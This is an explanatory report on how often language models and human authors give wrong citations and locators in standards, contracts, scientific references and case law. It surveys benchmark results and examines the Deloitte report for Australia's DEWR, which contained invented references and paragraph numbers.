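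In *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted 7,306 errors, such as inconsistent terms or faulty lists of references, in 488 Chinese national standards and asked models to find them. A finding counted only if the model gave the right location, category and type of error. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found 52%, compared with 83% for human reviewers. Dividing the work among several specialised agents raised the best result to 73%. A miss could mean that the model overlooked the error, misclassified it or put it in the wrong place, so these figures don't measure how often models give wrong locators.

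Two other studies score only the answer:

- *ReCon* (2026) had eight models act as auditors for the 93 controls of ISO/IEC 27002:2022. The prompt asked for a verdict of conformity or non-conformity, and the best model, IBM's small Granite 4.1, reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%.
- *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) used 30 queries about the National Electrical Code, the main US code for wiring. The scoring considered whether a reader could trace the answer back to the code, but gave no separate mark for the article number.

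Some developers avoid the problem by not letting the model choose the clause. *Triple-Phase Precision Control for Fire Safety Regulations Retrieval Combating LLM Hallucination Risks* (Sun, Chen and Bai, 2026) describes a system that uses fixed matching rules to find the relevant fire regulations and a model only to summarise them. The paper reports fewer errors than with ordinary search or a model alone. The clause number comes from the database, although the matching rules can still select the wrong clause.

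### Tests on contracts

A contract's clause numbers are specific to that document and can change with every draft, so a model cannot learn them in training and has to take them from the text. The available benchmarks mostly test whether the model finds the right words.

*ContractEval* (2025) gives a model a whole contract and a question, such as when the contract takes effect, then compares the sentences it quotes in answer with passages that experts marked. A model that quotes the right sentence loses no marks, even if it would have cited clause 8(b) as 8(a). *ACORD* (2025) tests searches for useful clauses in a collection where experts have rated each clause from one to five stars. If a clause refers to another section, the collection includes that section too, so there is no need to follow the section number. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) plants contradictions in contracts, including conflicting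 references to clauses, and records where they are. Like the Chinese test on standards, it measures how well models find faults in a document, not how accurately they cite it.

### The risk to engineers and auditors

There seems to be no documented accident or failed audit that resulted from a wrong clause number supplied by AI, but such harm is plausible. For example, an auditor who follows an undated reference to A.6.1 into the 2022 edition would check whether the company screens job candidates, and might never ask whether one employee can both request and approve a payment.

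In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. If a wrong clause number leads an engineer from a "shall" clause to a neighbouring "should" clause, a mandatory safety measure can look optional. With the opposite mistake, the engineer can waste money on something the standard only recommends.

Experts from the National Insulation Association found related errors in an AI-written specification they reviewed for the association's *Bad Specs*. The specification required a vapour retarder jacket "per ASTM C921", a real US standard that covers the properties of jacketing materials but not how well a jacket on this kind of foam keeps out vapour. It also cited ASTM C534, which covers both tubular and sheet insulation, without stating that pipes need the tubular form. These errors are a wrong standard and a missing detail, not a wrong clause number,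 but a contractor who followed either reference could install the wrong thing. The association presents the example as an illustration, not a case from a building site.

Better models may make the remaining errors harder to catch. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) quotes an engineer, Reynolds, who would not let AI control a whole design by itself even if it were one day right 98% of the time, because the other 2% would be harder to find.

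## Page numbers and other locators in scientific references

Scientists usually cite a whole paper, whereas engineers and lawyers cite a clause or a section. An entry in a reference list gives the authors, title, journal, year, volume, issue and pages, and often a DOI. In medicine it may also give a PMID, the article's number in the PubMed database. The pages given are the article's first and last. They help the reader find the paper but do not point to a passage in it, so they are part of the source identifier, like the volume and the DOI.

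A scientific author who ends a sentence with a reference implies that some passage of the cited paper supports it, but gives no pinpoint, so the reader has to find the passage. A database lookup can expose a wrong volume or DOI, but only reading the paper can show that no such passage exists. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) explains that medical researchers call a technical fault, such as a wrong page number, a citation error, and a claim that misrepresents its source, even in a paraphrase, a quotation error.

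### Quotation errors by human authors

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies in which researchers had checked 32,074 quotations in medical texts against their sources. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of quotations. One text examined in an early study made a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Minor errors made up 7.8% of quotations. One text referred to 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

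Many of the studies also count secondary quotations, such as citing a review article for a result that the review took from another paper. These made up 5.3% of quotations in the 18 studies that reported them. They resemble misplaced pinpoints because the claim may be true but the evidence is somewhere else.

Jergas and Baethge's earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), estimated a much higher total error rate of 25.4% from 28 studies, with 11.9% major errors. Papers quote each reference 1.56 times on average, so dividing errors by references instead of quotations inflates the rate. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* found errors in 14.5% of quotations but 24.1 errors per hundred references. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the 28 older studies, the result was 17.0%, and they found no trend in error rates over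 time.

The studies differ so widely that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so the average covers almost entirely human work from before chatbots.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, describe a survey that counted the focus groups in 220 published papers and found between 1 and 96 per paper. A later article used three focus groups and cited the survey as recommending that number, although the survey had not recommended any number. The researchers who did the survey checked 205 articles that cited their work and found that 50.7% had turned a description into a recommendation.

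Clinical guidelines contain quotation errors too. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether an article's title and abstract support a statement. They ran it on about 57,000 statements from 6,152 guideline articles, and it marked about 5% as contradicting their source. Two reviewers checked 100 of the marked statements and confirmed 32. According to one guideline, exercise before a knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit. The confirmed share suggests that sources contradict 1% to 2% of all the statements, not counting contradictions that the model missed or statements that the source doesn't address.

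### Accuracy of generated references, field by field

Early chatbots often invented whole papers. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Newer studies also score each field of the references that do exist. Three of them cover most of the fields:

- Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for six short literature reviews on mental disorders. They traced 141 of its 176 references to real papers and recorded the errors in those.
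- Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference. All three models could search the web.
- Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, put 350 questions about orthopaedic treatment to ChatGPT, with web search available, and compared the resulting 2,736 references with PubMed.

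The table shows the percentage of references with an error in each field. Rao and Callison-Burch also count a missing field as an error.

| Field | Linardon and colleagues | Rao and Callison-Burch | Bernstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 14.9 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Title | 15.6 | 19.4 | 30.7 |
| Journal | 15.2 | 12.4 | 18.9 |
| Year | 23.4 | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| Volume | 30.0 | 16.7 | 25.6 |
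| Issue | 27.9 | 28.0 | – |
| Pages | 29.8 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| DOI | 37.8 | 24.5 | – |
| PMID | – | – | 37.3 |

DOIs, PMIDs and issue numbers are among the least accurate fields wherever the researchers scored them, and the page range is wrong or missing in 22% to 30% of references. But numbers are not always less accurate than words. ChatGPT-5 got the year right more often than any other field, and it got titles wrong more often than page ranges. This was partly because it shortened titles or blended those of similar studies, and because Bernstein and colleagues counted every discrepancy.

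The good results for author names depend on lenient scoring. Rao and Callison-Burch compared only the first author's surname, which the prompt had already supplied. When they required all the surnames to match, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, close to the figure for pages. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) tested smaller open models and found that author names were the least accurate field, with less than 14% correct when the models wrote 15 references at a time. Titles and years were correct in 27% to 41% of cases.

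How well known a paper is affects the accuracy of its page range more than that of any other citation field. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, the models gave the right pages for 93.2% of highly cited papers, 74.9% of rarely cited ones and 41.4% of papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy for authors fell much less, from 97.3% to 79.8%. The models searched the web for nearly all the recent papers, so the problem was how they used the results.

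A false page range does more harm than a missing one. Most DOI errors in this test were omissions, but the models made up page numbers in 4.5% of cases, more often than any other field. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) also saw a model with web search invent page numbers it could not find. This stopped when software copied the records directly from a database.

About half of the references in each study were completely correct: 54.6% of the real ones from GPT-4o, 50.9% in the test with 931 papers and 49.3% from ChatGPT-5. Only 28 of ChatGPT-5's 350 answers had an error-free reference list. Most of the faulty references still lead to the right paper. Of the 1,372 references with an error in the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, 895 had only one or two bad fields, and just 14 had at least three fields from a different work. A wrong journal name is a stronger warning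 sign, because the DOI was also wrong in 98% of those cases.

None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better. There is also little evidence about wrong volume or page numbers in published AI-assisted papers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that other researchers found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The other researchers were looking for works that do not exist, so they did not count references that give the wrong page range for a real paper.

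### What a working DOI proves

A DOI resolves when the DOI system has a record for it and sends the reader to a web page. This proves that someone registered the DOI for some work. The reader still has to check that this work is the one cited and that it supports the claim.

According to Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the papers it had invented, and 21 of those DOIs (64%) led to real but unrelated articles. A link checker would have passed all 21. In a smaller test in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model supplied DOIs for 12 of 50 real publications. None of the DOIs was correct, and four led to other records.

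PMIDs offer even less protection because PubMed assigns them in sequence, so almost any number of plausible length belongs to an article. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions with references in seven formats. When the models gave only PMIDs, every number matched a real article, but the articles failed to support 96.3% of GPT-4o's claims and 85.7% of GPT-5's. One PMID that GPT-5 gave for a claim about skin moisturisers belonged to a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery. When the models gave ordinary references, such as those in APA style, fewer of the sources existed, but those that did failed to support a smaller share of the claims, about half.

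The Med-V1 model made these judgements from titles and abstracts, and it matches human experts in only about three quarters of such cases. Some of the claims it labelled "unsupported" may have support in the full text. This could explain part of the failure rate for ordinary references, but it could hardly explain the much higher rate for PMIDs.

Models that search databases rarely cite identifiers that don't resolve, but they still attach working ones to the wrong claims. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave AI agents ten biomedical search tools and a set of unsolved research questions. Only 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations failed to resolve. According to one AI judge, 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim. The figure was 10.6% according to a second judge from another model family.

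One agent wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a PMID that belongs to an eye study. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial in its text. The error was like a wrong pinpoint citation, except that the wrong number identified a whole paper instead of a passage within one. A reader would have found the evidence by looking up the trial by name, but not by clicking the link.

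The DOI system can also fail. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe a short paper on how male moths choose between younger and older females. Thousands of unrelated studies, including one on organic materials in electronic devices, cited it because of a fault in DOI resolution.

### Support for individual statements

To test whether a source contains the supporting passage that a citation implies, researchers divide an answer into statements and check each against the source it cites. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes SourceCheckup, an automated system that does this for medical questions. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources in the published version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not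 fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

These two figures for GPT-4o show that the errors cluster, with some answers fully supported and others containing several unsupported statements. More than half of the answers had full support. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of failing, only about a third of answers with three statements would have full support, and far fewer of the longer ones.

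GPT-4o is an old model by now, but newer ones show a similar gap between working links and real support. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports on general topics and checked the links in three steps: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the topic of the claim, and whether it supported the facts. Here are the results for three of the models:

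| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models given more material mix up which fact came from which page.

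The scoring was strict. If a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the earlier sentences without a link, including some the link may not have been intended to support. An AI judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The best model's 23% failure rate is therefore not directly comparable with the 16.9% for human authors in medicine, where people did the checking and the subject was different.

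Readers also need a source to be adequate for their purpose, a criterion that *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds to whether the source supports the statement. In health, adequacy depends on the study's design, date and population. A page can support a statement about a treatment in adults and still be a poor basis for treating a child.

### The VeriCite dataset

Most of these tests check only whether a source supports a claim. In November 2026, Liu, Zhou and colleagues published VeriCite, a dataset that also records how a citation misrepresents its source. It contains 1,453 citations, mostly from machine learning, each paired with the passage that should support it. Of these, 504 are correct and 949 are wrong in one of nine ways. The researchers asked eight models to categorize each pair. The last column gives the range of F1 scores for the models when they reasoned before answering.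 F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | What is wrong | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The passage does not support the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Entity error | A name or other detail differs | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Opposite | The claim reverses the finding | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Numeric error | A key number differs | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Over-generalization | The claim is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
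| Over-specific | The claim is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Tortured phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard term | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Partial evidence | The passage supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | Any other error | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

The models included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They were good at telling correct citations from wrong ones, with average F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.97. They were much worse at naming the type of error, with averages across all ten labels between 0.47 and 0.60. Alibaba's open Qwen-3.5 had the highest score, slightly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol.

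The high scores for spotting wrong citations probably overstate how well the models would do on real papers. Nearly half of the wrong citations belong to the easiest category, "no evidence". Most of the errors are deliberate alterations of correct citations, although the researchers found real published examples for every category except "other". Most importantly, each model received the relevant passage, whereas a reader checking an ordinary scientific citation first has to find the passage in the whole paper.

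Even when given the passage, the models sometimes detected an error but still accepted the citation. One passage reported that a new dataset had 1,593 annotations and an older one had 1,315. The citation said that the new dataset had 300 more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly calculated the difference as 278 but accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation" and labelled the citation correct.

Many human readers would accept that too, although the citation did not say "about 300" and the instructions listed altered numbers as errors. The model's arithmetic was right, but it applied a looser standard than the annotators did. Qwen-3.6-Plus did the same with words when it detected that a citation said "device learning" instead of "machine learning" but accepted the change as "a minor typo".

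## One government report checked reference by reference

People rarely publish a record of how they checked references, but a dispute over a report for the Australian government produced a detailed one. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte Australia to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a longer Final Report in July. After an academic and a journalist found false references in the Final Report, DEWR staff checked the footnotes of both documents one by one. DEWR (2025) released the results under freedom of information law, along with its letters and emails with Deloitte.

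### How the errors came to light

DEWR staff had already looked at the footnotes before publication, but nobody noticed that some of the cited works did not exist. On 1 July 2025, the staff sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting issues, nine about broken links and three about the report's own page numbering.

The report came out on 11 August. On 22 August, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent DEWR a welfare academic's concerns. The report attributed two books to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist, and an article by Terry Carney had the wrong title. The academic added that Carney's real article argues against the position for which Deloitte cited it. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic in nature" and misguided, so it remains in dispute whether the article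 supports the claim.

That afternoon, Deloitte wrote in a draft press statement that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It told DEWR in a letter that evening that the errors affected only the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist sent a second list, this time about a court case.

### Paragraphs that the *Amato* orders do not have

The case was Deanna Amato's challenge to a debt of A$2,754 under "robodebt", a government scheme that averaged people's yearly income over fortnights and claimed back welfare payments on that basis. Victoria Legal Aid represented Amato, and its *Explainer* (2019) reports that the government conceded the debt was unlawful and that Justice Davies of the Federal Court made consent orders, which both sides had agreed to, without a full hearing. Deloitte cited these orders as if they were a long judgment with numbered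 paragraphs.

The table sorts the errors in the *Amato* references by the five checks. It also includes one statute reference that DEWR staff found themselves.

| Reference in Deloitte's report | What is wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| *Amato*, paragraphs 25 and 26 | The orders have no such paragraphs and do not contain the quoted words | Non-existent location and invented quotation |
| *Amato*, paragraph 30 | The quoted words are in paragraph 9 | Non-existent location |
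| *Amato*, paragraphs 47 to 50 | The orders are too short | Non-existent location |
| *Amato* [2021] FCA 1019 | The number belongs to another case | Failed match check |
| Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, sections 42UC to 42UO | DEWR staff found no such sections | Non-existent location, or possibly a version error |

The reference to paragraph 30 looks like a misplaced pinpoint because the quotation is real and changing the number corrects it. But if the orders have no paragraph 25 and are numbered continuously, they have no paragraph 30 either, and a reader could detect the error just by looking at the last paragraph number. If Deloitte had cited paragraph 8 instead, the reader would have had to compare the wording. The same reasoning applies to paragraphs 47 to 50, which appear in footnote 57 of the Final Report but which the journalist did not mention.

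Deloitte cited paragraphs 25 and 26 for a statement by "Justice Davis", a misspelling of Davies, that the burden is on the decision-maker to be satisfied that a debt is owed. The journalist found no such statement in the orders, so changing the paragraph numbers would not correct the reference. The orders do contain a similar idea. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes the phrase "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed". Victoria Legal Aid had also argued in its submissions that the government could not shift the burden of proof to the individual. A reader who knew the case would therefore have found the invented quotation plausible, although it attributed something close to one side's argument to the judge.

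The citation [2021] FCA 1019 belongs to *CKL21 v Minister for Home Affairs*, a migration case of 27 August 2021. UNSW's *Cases added to CP tables* (2023), a list of court decisions, confirms this. According to the journalist, Deloitte used it for *Amato* in three places. The year alone should have raised doubts, since Justice Davies made the *Amato* orders in November 2019.

Both of Deloitte's documents cite the missing sections 42UC to 42UO. DEWR staff noted in one table that those numbers had "no content" and in the other that the sections did not exist. They linked to section 42U, a real provision about reasonable excuses. They did not record whether they had checked earlier versions of the Act, so the citations could still refer to a different version.

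### What the department's staff flagged

DEWR staff listed the footnotes in two tables, one for each document. For each reference, they recorded a verdict ("Accurate" or "Review required"), a note and usually a link. The tables have 185 rows, some of which cover several footnotes. In 87 rows, the reference gives a locator, not counting the first page of a journal article.

The staff flagged 59 of the 185 rows for review. They flagged 39 of the 87 references with a locator (45%) and 20 of the 98 without one (20%). This does not mean that the locators were the problem, because the notes give other reasons for nearly all of the 39 flags:

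| Reason for the flag | Rows with a locator |
|---|---|
| Staff could not find the work or concluded that it does not exist | 21 |
| A detail of the work or its link was wrong or unclear, such as an author, year or report number | 14 |
| The locator was wrong or did not match the link | 3 |
| No reason given | 1 |

Six of the 39 flags are for one invented book attributed to Crawford, and three more are for Carney's article, cited under the wrong title. Many of the references without a locator were to government web pages, which staff could confirm by clicking a link.

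Two of the three flags about a locator concern sections 42UC to 42UO. The third concerns a footnote that named topic 3.11 of a government guide but linked to topic 3.11.5. None of the three involves a page number, although 74 of the rows have one. The staff flagged a book by Valerie Braithwaite because it had a second author, but did not comment on its page range, which the table gives as "18–0".

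They also did not identify the errors in footnote 57. They flagged the *Amato* citation because they could not find the decision, and noted that the case exists. They did not record that the number belongs to another case or that the paragraphs do not exist. The tables cover only footnotes, so they omit the other two paragraph references on the journalist's list.

### What "Accurate" meant

DEWR staff marked as accurate 48 references that included a locator. Some of the links opened the cited text, such as section 42AF(2)(d) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. Others opened a page that showed only that the work exists.

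Footnote 50, for example, cites page 626 and paragraph 25 of the High Court decision *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZMDS*. The staff passed it with a link to a summary of the case. They passed a citation to pages 259 to 263 of the textbook *Understanding Regulation* with a link to the publisher's page for the paperback, and one to a chapter by Rik van Berkel with a link to a page headed "Request PDF". They may also have had the book or the full judgment open, but nothing in the tables indicates that they did.

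The tables also have no column for the claim each reference was supposed to support. A checker could record that a book existed and had the right author and year, but had no set place to record whether page 29 supported the sentence in the report. A reference marked "Accurate" had usually passed two of the five checks, existence and match, and for some statutes the location check as well.

The staff did not apply even these checks consistently:

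- Five footnotes cite a Commonwealth Ombudsman report on robodebt as "Report No 3 of 2017". The staff flagged three of them, noting in two cases that the report is No 2, and passed the other two. In four of the five rows, they linked to the same file.
- Footnotes 73 and 81 of the Final Report give identical references to an article by Mireille Hildebrandt, with the same pages. The staff flagged the first because the journal recommends a different form of citation, and passed the second.
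- The Statement of Assurance places a 2018 article by Carney in the *Monash University Law Review*, while the Final Report places an article with the same title in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*. The staff passed both, although at least one is wrong unless the article appeared twice.

The mistake about the Ombudsman report is visible on its title page, yet the staff missed it in two of five attempts. Wrong page numbers take longer to detect, so the staff are unlikely to have checked all 74 page references and found every one correct. They probably checked page numbers only after finding a problem with the work.

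The tables cannot show how many of the page numbers were wrong, so they do not give an error rate for pinpoints. The three flags out of 59 do not mean that only 5% of the errors concerned locators. The tables also show little about how well careful people could do, because the released documents do not include the staff's instructions or the time they had. "Review required" may have been a request for Deloitte to look again rather than a finding of error. The case is good evidence that a long list of references marked "Accurate" can contain many pinpoints that nobody appears to have compared with the source.

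### Replacements without page numbers

Deloitte's letter of 22 August included replacements for 11 of the faulty footnotes. The invented book attributed to Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, had appeared in six of them, each time with a different page range: 45–6, 45–47, 47–9, 112–14, 112–15 and 122–5. The different ranges made it look as if someone had consulted the book repeatedly for different points. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same chapter, by Crawford and two colleagues, and gave no page numbers.

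None of the other five replacements has a pinpoint either. The original reference to Carney's article gave the locator "32, 32–48", which covers 17 pages starting from the article's first page, although it looks precise. The corrected reference gives only the title, journal, year and issue. Deloitte replaced the invented article attributed to Adams, about the social security system, with a real article by Adams about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner, and added another article about regulation.

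Readers can find the new sources, but they have to read a whole chapter or article to find the support for a claim. The original footnotes cited specific pages, so a reader could have looked one up and discovered the error. Deloitte also chose the new sources after writing the sentences they were meant to support. The sentences may still be right, but this suggests that the claims did not come from the original references.

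Deloitte may not have kept all of these replacements. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces a newspaper article, reports that the revised version deleted a dozen references to the two Crawford books.

### What the AI tools did

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. Before issuing the two documents, the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's internal AI platform, for two publishing tasks. MyAssist ran on older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

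In the first task, the team gave the tools a summary of the *Amato* case and asked for a shorter one. In the second, it gave them a list of sources and the draft citations to complete and format according to a style guide. Either task could produce false locators if the model had no page or paragraph number to copy. According to Deloitte, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

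Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the AI tools had caused errors in "certain citations", but did not say which ones. RealKM quotes an unnamed source who said that Deloitte's internal investigation linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about AI. Both accounts could be true, since failing to check a model's output is also a human error.

No released record shows whether the AI tools caused any particular error. The draft citations from before the AI step could show which numbers it changed, but the released letters do not include them. Some mistakes, such as naming the wrong Senate committee, could easily be human. Two web addresses in the footnotes are more direct signs of AI use. They end in the names of government websites followed by "+2" or "+10", which resemble the source labels in ChatGPT's search answers. Someone probably copied text from a chatbot,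 but the addresses do not show that the chatbot invented any particular page.

### The corrected report and the refund

DEWR (2025) released a second set of letters about what followed. On 8 September, Tania Rishniw, a DEWR deputy secretary, wrote to Deloitte that nobody had told the department AI had caused the errors. She said Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

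Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September, after an independent review under its chief risk officer. It had amended the references and rewritten the summary of *Amato*, but said its findings and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) includes a notice that the firm had corrected citations, but does not list them.

The corrected Final Report also discloses the use of AI tools, based on ChatGPT, that DEWR had approved and hosted. These tools helped analyse the computer code behind the compliance system. Deloitte had used separate tools on the citations, and it mentioned no similar disclosure for those in its letter.

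In a letter of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". No court was involved, so the consequences were contractual and reputational. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the Department of Finance told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, or about 22%.

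## Why locators go wrong more easily than titles

A pinpoint citation is correct only if it cites the right source. If a lawyer cites the wrong judgment, paragraph 59 of it is the wrong paragraph, whatever it contains. In any set of citations, the share with a correct pinpoint therefore cannot exceed the share with a correct source.

### The probability argument

Let S mean that the citation names the right source, and L that the locator gives the right place in it. Then:

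P(S and L) = P(S) × P(L given S)

The second factor is the chance that the locator is right when the source is right. A locator with several levels adds a factor for each level. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model names the right Act in 98% of its citations. When the Act is right, it gives the right section 90% of the time, and when the section is right, it gives the right paragraph 90% of the time:

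0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

This model gets the Act wrong once in 50 citations but the full reference wrong about once in five.

The factors have to be conditional because errors in one citation tend to occur together, so multiplying unconditional accuracy rates can greatly exaggerate how often a full reference is wrong. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, when the year was wrong, the journal or conference was also wrong in 87% of cases and the DOI in 91%. Multiplying the separate accuracies of their nine fields would predict that about 18% of references are completely correct, or slightly more because some fields don't apply to every paper. The actual figure was 50.9%.

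The argument shows that a pinpoint can be no more reliable than its source, but not how much less reliable it is. If P(L given S) is 1, the two are equally reliable. The argument also compares the pinpoint with the source rather than with the source's title, which can contain a mistake, such as a missing subtitle, and still lead to the right work.

### Whether vague citations only hide the error

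The gap in errors between locators and titles may be partly an effect of measurement. A citation to a whole judgment asserts less than a citation to paragraph 59, so it is harder to get wrong. A writer may misremember where the court made a point in either case, but the mistake is visible only in the precise citation.

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave four open-weight models complete documents divided into numbered chunks and asked 585 questions about them. They changed only the chunk size, from one sentence to 32. An AI judge scored citation precision (the share of cited chunks with any relevant content) and citation recall (whether the cited chunks together supported the statement).

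The combined score was lowest for chunks of one or two sentences and usually highest for chunks of four to eight. In statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a precision of 0.31 with two-sentence chunks and 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks. Moving each model from single sentences to the chunk size that gave its best citations changed the correctness of its answers by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

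Much of this supports the objection. A chunk counted as relevant if any sentence in it was relevant, so a model that picked the sentence next to the right one failed with small chunks and passed with large ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that larger chunks turn near misses into hits.

They deny that the scoring explains the whole pattern, because recall is calculated the same way however the text is divided, and it still fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of 16 comparisons. That shows that very large chunks tend to lower recall, but it doesn't explain why small ones score badly. A better argument is that recall for the two largest models peaked at intermediate sizes, and with smaller chunks their citations gave less support even though they covered about as much text.

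Another weakness of the comparison is that it matches statements by the number of sentences they cite. A model can cite eight sentences with one choice if the chunks are eight sentences long, but it must make eight choices if the chunks are single sentences. Statements for which a model picks eight or more separate sentences are probably harder to support in the first place.

The objection is partly right, since some of the gap between pinpoint and whole-source citations comes from errors that vague citations hide. But it applies only when the writer had a place in mind. If a model produces a paragraph number only because someone asked for one, the precise citation adds a false statement that a vague one would not. In statutes and standards, the locator identifies the rule, so leaving it out also removes part of the claim.

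A test could separate these effects by requiring citations at both levels. *FinRAGBench-V* (2025), a benchmark on financial documents, requires a model to cite both a page and the region of that page that contains the answer. Researchers can then measure how often the region is right when the page is right, which is the conditional factor in the formula.

### Numbers that cannot be worked out

A title usually describes its subject, so a model that has learned what a paper is about can narrow down the possible titles. A passage's page number can't be inferred this way, because it depends on the typesetting and on what else is in the volume. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* makes the same point about DOIs, which have to be looked up.

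Section and paragraph numbers are slightly more regular, because they run in order and related provisions are often neighbours. This may help a model get close to the right number without matching it exactly, which would fit the many citations to real but wrong provisions found in the studies of statutes.

The way publishers assign the numbers makes them arbitrary, but the effect of this on accuracy is harder to isolate. Rao and Callison-Burch found that models gave the correct page range for 93.2% of highly cited papers but only 41.4% of papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy for titles fell less, from 90.6% to 71.6%. The comparison favours titles because the prompt had supplied them, but most of the title errors were minor differences in form.

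### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect errors about arbitrary facts. They consider facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. The argument has four steps:

1. Some true facts are missing from the training text.
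2. An estimate devised by Alan Turing gives their weight. The chance that the next fact is a new one is roughly the share of facts in the sample that have appeared exactly once. If many facts have appeared only once so far, many others have probably not appeared yet.
3. A calibrated model assigns probabilities that match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster predicts a 30% chance. Such a model has to reserve some probability for facts it has not seen.
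4. The model cannot tell the true unseen facts from the false ones, which are far more numerous. Nearly all of the reserved probability therefore goes to false statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

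Here s is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

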